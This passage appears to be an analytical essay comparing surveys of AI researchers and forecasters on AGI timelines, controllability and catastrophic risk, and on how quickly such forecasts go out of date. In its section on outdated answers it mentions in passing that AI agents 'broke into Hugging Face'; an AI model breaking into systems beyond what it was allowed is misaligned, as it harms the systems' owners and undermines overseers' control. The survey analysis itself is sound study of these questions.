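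The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others overstated the risks, and wanted AGI sooner. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and wanted more caution. Respondents also rated the statement that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. We would expect this difference if people's main worry about AGI is losing control of it.

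In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". This is hard to interpret as evidence on feasibility because the statement combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves attention. Since 77 per cent also said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they feared disasters from less advanced systems. Safety researchers were the most likely to think existing methods could produce AGI. They were also among the most cautious, and most of them wanted to build it "eventually, but not soon". But the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey.

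Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research, because people who had never heard of ideas such as instrumental convergence were less worried. The link is weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which explains about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

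The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows nearly the opposite pattern. Members of the public expected slower progress than the experts did, and only 42 per cent of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts. Superforecasters, whose median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts', were the most hopeful at 69.8 per cent. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the individuals who expect AGI soonest are the happiest about it. Taken together, though, the two surveys don't support the idea that believing in the singularity makes people either want it or fear it.

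Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting with AI development to doing it autonomously, but they disagreed about what would happen after that point, when an intelligence explosion would begin.

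### How soon the answers go out of date

AI Impacts published its latest survey 21 months after researchers answered it. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months throughout that period, it grew nearly fortyfold before the results came out. The researchers also answered before AI agents wrote most of Anthropic's code or broke into Hugging Face.

AI systems can improve substantially even while a quick survey is open. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its spring survey, the best systems could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent reliability. The median expert predicted this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

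Longer-term forecasts have fared no better. In 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI no more than a 30 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and Claude's part in proving it in November 2026 may already count as AI solving one.
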